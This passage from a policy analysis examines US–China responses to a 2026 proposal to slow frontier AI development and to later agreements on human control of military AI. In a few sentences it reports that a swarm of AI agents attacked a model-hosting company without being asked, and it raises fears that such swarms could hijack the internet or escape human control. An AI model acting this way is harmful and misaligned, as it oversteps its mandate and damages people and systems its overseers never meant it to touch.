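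China's proposals required it to give up even less. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, which is useful to them and no burden on a country of China's size. His government also accepted that it might lose a vote in Shanghai, but not on anything that would slow a Chinese laboratory. Inviting the United States carried little risk too, because China would have had to share its influence over WAICO only if the Americans accepted, and after Kratsios's speech it could be fairly sure that they wouldn't.

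Six months of caution is the only item on the list that would require the side proposing it to give up frontier capability. In 2025 Amodei mentioned that the United States might be able to take that time, but no government had promised to do so. He called directly for slower frontier AI development in September 2026, more than a year after Chinese readers had learned his views on export controls.

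China could have made a comparable offer on safety testing. *2028* reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Beijing could have invited foreign evaluators to test those companies' best models before release. This would have delayed some launches and exposed some weaknesses, and Washington would have found it much harder to dismiss than a seat in Shanghai.

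## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for slower AI progress so that safety research could catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says they wanted the slowdown to be international. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the way forward included coordinating to slow development "as needed". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that neither OpenAI nor the other company it quotes introduced a formal pause.

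A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause the training of frontier models together, under strict conditions, to gain time for safety work.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his own name for slowing down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

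By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He proposed three steps:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, check its safety commitments and report incidents | Each company separately |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government help on legal obstacles |
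| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them | Rival governments |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said the steps need not come in strict order and that some would be much harder than others.

He also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

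In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said it had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable.

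### How much slowing the plan allows

Under the September essay's proposal, democracies could slow down by no more than the lead that American companies held over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for this limit. He expected the Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if those projects escaped disaster, he thought they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

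Amodei therefore wanted a bigger lead, one "as large as possible", nearly the phrase Sullivan used about chips in 2022. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and better protection against model theft. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his forecast that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

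Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but most estimates put the American lead at little more than half a year. Under his own condition, American companies could slow down by a year only if the lead grew or China slowed down too. The plan therefore aims for both, and a Chinese official could easily see the effort to widen the lead as a reason to refuse to slow down.

He had more modest expectations of what China might sign. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he wanted any agreement to be either strongly verified or so limited that breaking it would not bring an existential military advantage. His narrowest example was a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI. The next narrowest were tests of models for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought an agreement to slow AI as a whole would be much harder, because the temptation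 to break it could be enormous.

Under the November version, the United States would seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so Chinese negotiators would have little reason to expect chips in return for a limit. Japan got a freeze on American fortifications in 1922, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty got a promise of civil nuclear technology. China would get little besides a safer world, and would see that as a benefit only if it believed in the danger.

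Bauschard, an American writer on education, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and electricity. He also thinks the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but then treats Chinese AI as a weapon the Chinese state controls. This is a little unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities, but it is a good objection to the idea that the United States would be safe once it was far enough ahead.

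Bauschard's most serious worry is that Beijing would see a widening American lead as a reason to act before it fell too far behind. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. In Powell's model of war, a sudden shift in power creates the same incentive to act early. A lead that grows over three to five years is a slower shift, but Amodei himself called those years the most important geopolitically.

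### What Beijing said, and who said it

China responded officially on 14 September, when a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. He answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he added that all parties should work together. In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not accuse Amodei of trying to keep China behind.

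*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and described its plan as choking off China first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards. It said the plan's true purpose was to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance.

An editorial in the state-owned *China Daily* saw the proposal as a "coordinated play" by American executives. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial alleged that they wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors excited about American AI. It also compared the companies' coordination to a club drafting its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

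The charge that Amodei's proposal excludes China is only partly right. Under his second step, companies in democracies would write standards before China had any say, but his third step does involve China. Beijing had done something similar with WAICO, whose founding agreement it signed in July without the United States.

*Global Times*, a state newspaper, chose the researchers it interviewed, but they were not speaking for the government. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's financial interest, since Chinese open models compete with its products. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, doubted that any slowdown would happen and thought every company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'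 is not real conflict*).

Some Western coverage made these voices sound more official than they were. Stan reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony. The ministry did use those words, but according to *Global Times*, it was responding to American accusations about distillation on the Wednesday before the essay appeared. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from a newspaper.

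Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, may not have been responding to Amodei's proposal when he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back. The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying the *Washington Post*, presents the accusation as a direct comment on the slowdown plan, but the passage it quotes is about restrictions on access to technology and mentions neither Amodei nor his proposal. Chen's essay appeared the day after Amodei's, in a magazine under China's internet regulator, so he may well have finished it before Amodei's was published.

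Chen wrote that American AI could find software weaknesses quickly and at scale, and carry out complex attacks on China's critical infrastructure. An American slowdown would delay that danger without China having to sign anything, so a security minister with those fears might have been expected to welcome at least that half of the plan. Ma gave the simplest explanation for Beijing's silence about it, which is that nobody expected the Americans to slow down.

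### Distrust, bargaining or both

Export controls don't by themselves give China a reason to refuse a limit, because the controls will probably continue whether it refuses or not. They may even reduce what China would lose by accepting. In the worked example, the follower expected its chance of coming first to fall from 45 per cent to 20, a loss of 12.5. If controls had already lowered that chance to 30 per cent and the limit would still leave it at 20, accepting would mean a loss of only 5. This smaller loss is perhaps the best argument for negotiating from a large lead.

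However, the controls also affect trust. If they led the follower to double its estimate of the chance that the leader would cheat, from 30 per cent to 60, the part of the loss that comes from possible cheating would rise from 6 to 12. The total loss would then be 17, compared with 18.5 before. After years of widening the gap, the leader would have made the limit barely easier to accept.

Refusing can also be a way to bargain. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, told reporters that if the United States wanted cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and similar measures. He said dialogue on sensitive technical issues required "mutual political trust" first. Neither he nor anyone else quoted said how much China would do in return. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's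 access to the computing power that frontier AI needs.

Some of the distrust is evidently sincere. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) recalls telling a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believed democracies should stay ahead in AI because it would bring enormous power. The acquaintance found this too simple to be the whole explanation. Zhang argues that political analysts in Beijing search American balance sheets and opinion polls for a motive, and often miss that the people involved believe what they say. The illusion of transparency described by Kahneman and Renshon is the same problem from the side of the people being misread.

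She also quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose personal blog post spread widely in September. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. Liu works for a competitor, but he was not stating an official position, and he even broke off one passage for fear of the censors.

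Liu was not enthusiastic about racing. He expected AI to match his programming skill within a year, and said he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he slacked off. His situation was close to a trust dilemma, with careers at stake instead of national security. Liu might have read Amodei sympathetically if he had believed that Anthropic would slow down too.

### A Chinese warning about the same risk

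On 14 September, the day of Guo's press conference, China published an updated AI safety framework, which a standards body had written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, the drafters wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of technology moving faster than people could anticipate or control "demands attention and vigilance".

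Chinese officials could hardly have drafted a national framework in the two days after Amodei's essay, so they probably identified the risk independently. The framework is therefore better evidence of their views than a polite reply to an American would have been. It makes it less likely that Beijing rejected the plan because its officials had never heard of the problem or thought it was science fiction.

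The quoted passages are weaker evidence about how worried China's leaders were. A standards body can list a risk even if the Politburo has given it little thought. The phrase "attention and vigilance" also commits nobody to a limit. Two governments can write that AI may escape control while one puts the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. Nothing in the passages suggests an estimate near the 31 per cent that the follower in the worked example needed.

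The *China Daily* editorial opposed a slowdown written by American companies but was open to discussion between governments. After attacking the American executives, it said the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone" and pointed to planned talks on AI safety. Reactive devaluation might explain part of this difference, but the terms also differed, since the talks did not require China to accept a permanent second place.

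A government that shares the fear of recursive self-improvement might also draw the opposite conclusion from Amodei's and speed up. If AI that builds better AI gives its owner a runaway advantage, the country in second place has more reason to hurry. The belief makes AI seem both more dangerous and more valuable, so knowing that Beijing holds it is not enough to tell whether it pushes Chinese policy toward restraint or speed.

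### Fear of losing the lead in Washington

President Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the plan on the same Monday, for nearly opposite reasons. Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins".

The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. He also thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson was partly answering a different proposal. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was milder. He wanted companies to answer for what they created but said it was important to stay ahead of China. Amodei's essay had cited Bessent in support of its warning about a Chinese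 lead.

President Trump said the plan would help China, and Chinese newspapers said it would hold China back, because they were looking at different parts of it. Trump and Johnson objected to slowing American companies, while *Global Times* objected to the chip controls and the distillation crackdown. A plan that combined something each government disliked might have worked as a compromise if both had been negotiating it. But Amodei could not deliver either part, because he could not change American law or lift an export control.

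NDTV observes that Trump and Amodei agreed on keeping China from catching up. The experts in Qi's article therefore saw the whole American argument as a choice between two ways of holding China back. They had a point about the shared aim, but they missed that the two sides disagreed about how fast American AI should advance, and that pace would affect China a great deal.

Trump was speaking less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and he was also answering domestic critics who wanted regulation. His record gives little sign that he privately favoured a mutual slowdown, but if he did, he would have had reason not to offer one before Xi arrived.

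### Support from rivals and the coming share sale

Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Approval from direct competitors suggests that reactive devaluation need not defeat every proposal. Their position also differed from China's, because a common rate of progress would leave the American companies roughly where they stood relative to each other, while Chinese companies would start from behind and with fewer chips.

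Critics found the agreement between competitors itself suspicious. In a BBC report cited by *Global Times*, the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that following Amodei's argument would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of many hundreds of billions of dollars. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains from describing AI as decisive for civilisation, because investors and governments then treat it as "strategic infrastructure".

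Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also says that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could drop any that got in its way.

A company selling shares has reason to exaggerate how powerful its products are, but also to avoid promising slower growth, which investors dislike. The charge therefore fits the warnings in the essay better than the proposal. It fits best if the company expects no slowdown, because it can then gain a reputation for caution without losing sales.

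Critics were also suspicious of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Musk signed it in the year he founded xAI, and critics accused him of wanting time to catch up. In 2026, the suspicion was instead that a leading developer was using a slowdown to stay ahead. Both accusations can be reasonable, because a limit on all developers helps any that would otherwise have lost ground.

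The embedded evaluators were Anthropic's main evidence of good faith in September. The offer is worth something because they could embarrass the company. Karpf doubts they would be independent. He asks who would pay them and expects that people earning a fifth of what their colleagues earn would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He also notes that supervisors inside banks have influence because the law puts them there. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would answer that last objection if Congress passed it.

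A sceptic in Beijing would want evidence other than Anthropic's willingness to admit evaluators. Evaluators do not slow a company down, and Anthropic could have admitted them even if it cared only about its lead. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but a Chinese reader would find that hard to check. It would be much easier to see Anthropic hold back a finished model for six months while competitors released theirs.

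### Who would pay for an American slowdown

Much of the quarrel depends on what Chinese AI companies would do if American ones slowed down, a factual question that neither government answered. ChinaTalk tried to estimate this in December 2026. It concluded that China was about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would have been 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

The first number comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The second builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rented abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should have given the Americans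 a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation cut that lead by about half, or 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Distillation is only part of what Chinese companies gain from being behind. They also read American research, copy proven methods and buy last year's training materials for a fraction of the original price, and some may steal models. ChinaTalk suspects the total gain is somewhat more than 6.5 months.

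All of these figures are rough. IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and other estimates vary widely. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk would add two months for this, which would bring the gap closer to nine months than seven. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that limited computing power had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and American companies also benefit from Chinese discoveries.

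The benefit of distillation may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see many of the steps the model takes when it writes and tests software, and Chinese companies can train on those steps. This is a safety concern because recursive self-improvement also needs AI that writes software well.

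ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restraint. In the first, the government limits companies' use of resources such as computing power or AI that automates research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If the 13-month lead cited above comes from having sixteen times the computing power, which is four doublings, then each doubling is worth a little over three months. An American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would therefore lose about three months, before counting any effect on China.

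Under the second, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for longer safety tests. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing. A six-month delay would make Chinese companies wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow.

A simple formula brings out what the disagreement depends on. Let $G$ be the lead in months, $s$ the number of months by which American companies slow down, and $f$ the share of that delay that also hits Chinese companies. The remaining lead is

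$$G-s(1-f).$$

ChinaTalk does not estimate $f$ directly, and the values below are only illustrations:

| Effect on Chinese companies | Lead at the start | After a 6-month slowdown | After a 12-month slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.5 months | 0.5 months | China leads by 5.5 months |
| Half the American delay | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| The full American delay | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
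| No delay, and no drafting either | 13 months | 7 months | 1 month |

The claim that slowing helps China is right in a narrow sense whenever $f$ is below 1, because the gap shrinks. But China takes the lead only if the slowdown is long and Chinese companies hardly depend on American work. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states the claim without either condition. *America First*, an essay arguing that the United States might pace AI on its own, notes that people who fear that China will overtake it sometimes hold other views that imply this is less likely. Someone who says that China's progress comes largely from copying should expect an American slowdown to slow China as well.

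The last row shows a tension in Amodei's plan. Ending distillation and every other kind of drafting might double the American lead. But Chinese companies that no longer relied on American models would no longer slow down when the Americans did, so each month of American caution would reduce the lead by more. After a year, the United States would be about as far ahead as if Chinese companies had kept drafting and suffered half the delay.

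The numbers also partly support the dominance reading. In most cases in the table, the United States is still ahead after a year, and ChinaTalk cites this as a reason for Washington to regulate without waiting for China. A Chinese official would read that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, partly because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had the same problem in 1946, when it reassured Congress that America would keep its atomic advantage if the plan failed.

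A slowdown alone would still threaten China far less than the demands that came with it. The slowdown would either narrow the gap or leave it unchanged, while the demands are meant to widen it. If China objected to the effect on its position, *Global Times* was right to concentrate on the demands about chips and distillation.

A slowdown would delay American companies' sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese competitors. NDTV reports that Beijing could respond to the chip and distillation demands by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. It also reports that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

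The two sides disagree about how far apart their models are. Qi's article in *Global Times* cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. *Global Times* also quoted the head of Hugging Face as saying that China could catch up within the year. A small difference in test scores can represent many months of work, so these figures may be compatible with ChinaTalk's. But a Chinese official who believed China was about to draw level would see a joint slowdown as giving up the lead just before China could take it, while an American who believed in a 13-month lead might think the United States could join one at little risk.

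## Human control of weapons and the US–China incident channel, 2024–2026

The United States and China rejected each other's broad plans for AI but agreed on three narrower measures. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, they also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. Over the same two years, one or both governments turned down several longer texts on military AI, most of them also non-binding.

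### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Reuters reported, in a story carried by Dawn, that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The two governments' accounts of this agreement match more closely than their accounts of either later agreement.

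Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He did not claim that it had stopped anything, and in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI, and said "you need to start somewhere". Xi objected to American chip controls at the meeting that produced the statement, and Biden defended them, so China accepted the statement without getting any relief on chips.

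Two months earlier, China had declined a similar pledge in Seoul, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that 96 countries attended and 61 signed, including the United States. The nuclear pledge, quoted in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), covered "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. This is broader than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use them. A general who wanted software to sort radar warnings or suggest targets could therefore accept the Lima wording but worry about the Seoul wording.

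China did not explain its refusal. Fox News (2024) reports that when journalists asked about it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning pointed to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. Sullivan could not say what had changed by November and told reporters to ask the Chinese. The narrower wording of the Lima statement may have been enough to explain the change. Xi was also one of two authors in Lima, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of dozens of signatories. The Seoul text also had many other clauses that China could have disliked.

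### The same principle with more countries in the room

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to UN records. The United States voted against it and China abstained. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of "command, control and communications", and urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that such a system includes tools for detecting an attack and planning a response as well as for sending the order to fire.

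The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for these systems, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. The American and Chinese governments evidently want to be able to use AI around the decision to fire, if not to make it, and the Lima sentence allowed that.

Washington had a broader objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation voted against it in late 2025, repeating the objection to central control of AI that Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, had made at the Security Council. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, and the main change between the two votes was that Trump had become president.

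The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced an entirely voluntary text, REAIM (2026). It invites states to test their systems, keep records, train their officers and make sure AI supports human judgement without replacing it. It also suggests sharing information where national security allows, and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed at once. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, later listed 45 signatories, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan, but neither the United States nor China.

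RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that this text contains no pledge on nuclear weapons. China still stayed out, so the nuclear clause was probably not its only difficulty in Seoul. Dawn's report gives no reason from either government. Several people at the summit blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and an adviser on the process thought some countries disliked endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not. That is a fair description of competition in weapons, but it is hard to see how a voluntary promise to keep records would restrict an army.

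| Non-binding text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

### A dialogue with two names

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng talked for twelve hours in Manhattan. The next day, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent announced "something called the USA-China AI Dialogues" and an "incident line" for emergencies. He said the next step was to agree on protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. The Chinese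 account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade. Its one sentence on AI mentions neither a framework nor an incident line.

By the end of that week, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House had changed its name for the dialogue to the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The name itself matters little, but the two governments were describing their agreement in separate documents, and they may find it harder to agree on what counts as an "incident" than on what to call the technology.

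Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Washington might not have had to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July if an incident means harm to the other country. But if it means any serious loss of control over an AI system, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure at a leading American company.

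In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes arms control, which sets limits, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. China could accept it without asking whether it preserved the American lead, because it does not restrict what either country builds. Seven months earlier, both governments had declined the A Coruña text, which also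 suggested crisis communication. They seem to have objected more to the forum, or to the rest of the text, than to crisis communication itself.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That quotation does not mention military decisions. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

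The evidence for a military rule comes from one side, and from an official who was presenting it as a major achievement of the trip. He may well have described the conversation accurately. But the leaders did put something else in writing that day, reaffirming in a joint declaration with Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). They could reuse existing wording for that, whereas a sentence on AI would have needed agreed definitions, and perhaps Putin's consent.

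Bessent gave three versions of the rule in one interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A commander who launched 500 drones and let them pick their own targets for an hour would comply with the third version, because a person started the operation. The first version would require a person to take part in every choice of target, and the army would lose much of the speed it wanted from the drones.

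Both armies want that speed. Frudd reports that in September Pete Hegseth, head of the US military department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves each strike within two seconds has little control over the decision.

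Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he treated the two separately in practice. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad, on 16 November, three days before the meeting. His remark is true of the weakest version of the rule, but the strongest version would restrict something the two armies are competing over.

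### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva ended talks on weapons that select and attack targets without a person. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block them. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

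Some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying a Swiss broadcaster, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says they wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, but this is the reporter's explanation, not an official one. Neither outlet gives China's position. China had abstained in 2023, when 164 countries voted for a milder resolution (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet while another blocks it, so a government's silence reveals little about its position.

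Within one week, the American government announced that humans must be involved in military decisions and opposed a treaty that might have required their involvement. The two positions are compatible if it objects to being bound by a treaty rather than to the principle. It could also point out that compliance would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. An inspector looking at a drone cannot see whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an update could change that overnight.

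### What the accepted limits cost

| | Capability given up | Effect on the ranking | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | None that either side was known to want | None | None |
| Incident channel | None, though a report may reveal secrets | None | None |
| Shenzhen, weakest version | Almost none | None | None |
| Shenzhen, strongest version | Weapons that choose their own targets | Possible | Needed, but not agreed |

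It did little harm here that the proposal came from a rival. The United States proposed an alert system before the September summit, and China accepted a channel, perhaps because the channel had too little substance to arouse suspicion.

The acceptance rule from the arms-race models explains why the nuclear sentence was so easy to agree on. Neither side lost position by accepting it, and the harm from cheating, $K$, was small, because a country whose rival lets a machine launch its missiles does not become safer by doing the same. Each side would probably have kept people in charge whatever the other did, unless its government was so afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack that it wanted retaliation to be automatic. For drones, $K$ is much larger, because a side that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. This makes human control harder to accept on the battlefield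 than for nuclear launches.

### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Sullivan thought the Lima sentence began to lay a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety, and some later events support him. He had no assurance that Trump would keep to it, but Trump's government then created a regular dialogue, and the subject widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general.

The 2026 promise was broader than the 2024 one but less formal. Both governments included the 2024 promise in their official summaries, while the evidence for the 2026 one is a television interview. A year after Lima, neither government voted for the UN's stricter version of the same idea.

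The two governments can't be accepting these agreements only because they are non-binding, since they also turned down other non-binding texts. RSIS suggests that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, which nuclear states wanted to avoid. A more plausible sceptical explanation is that each government accepts wording that describes what it already does and refuses wording that others could later quote against it. This fits the nuclear votes well but A Coruña less well, because much of the A Coruña text describes what a competent army does anyway.

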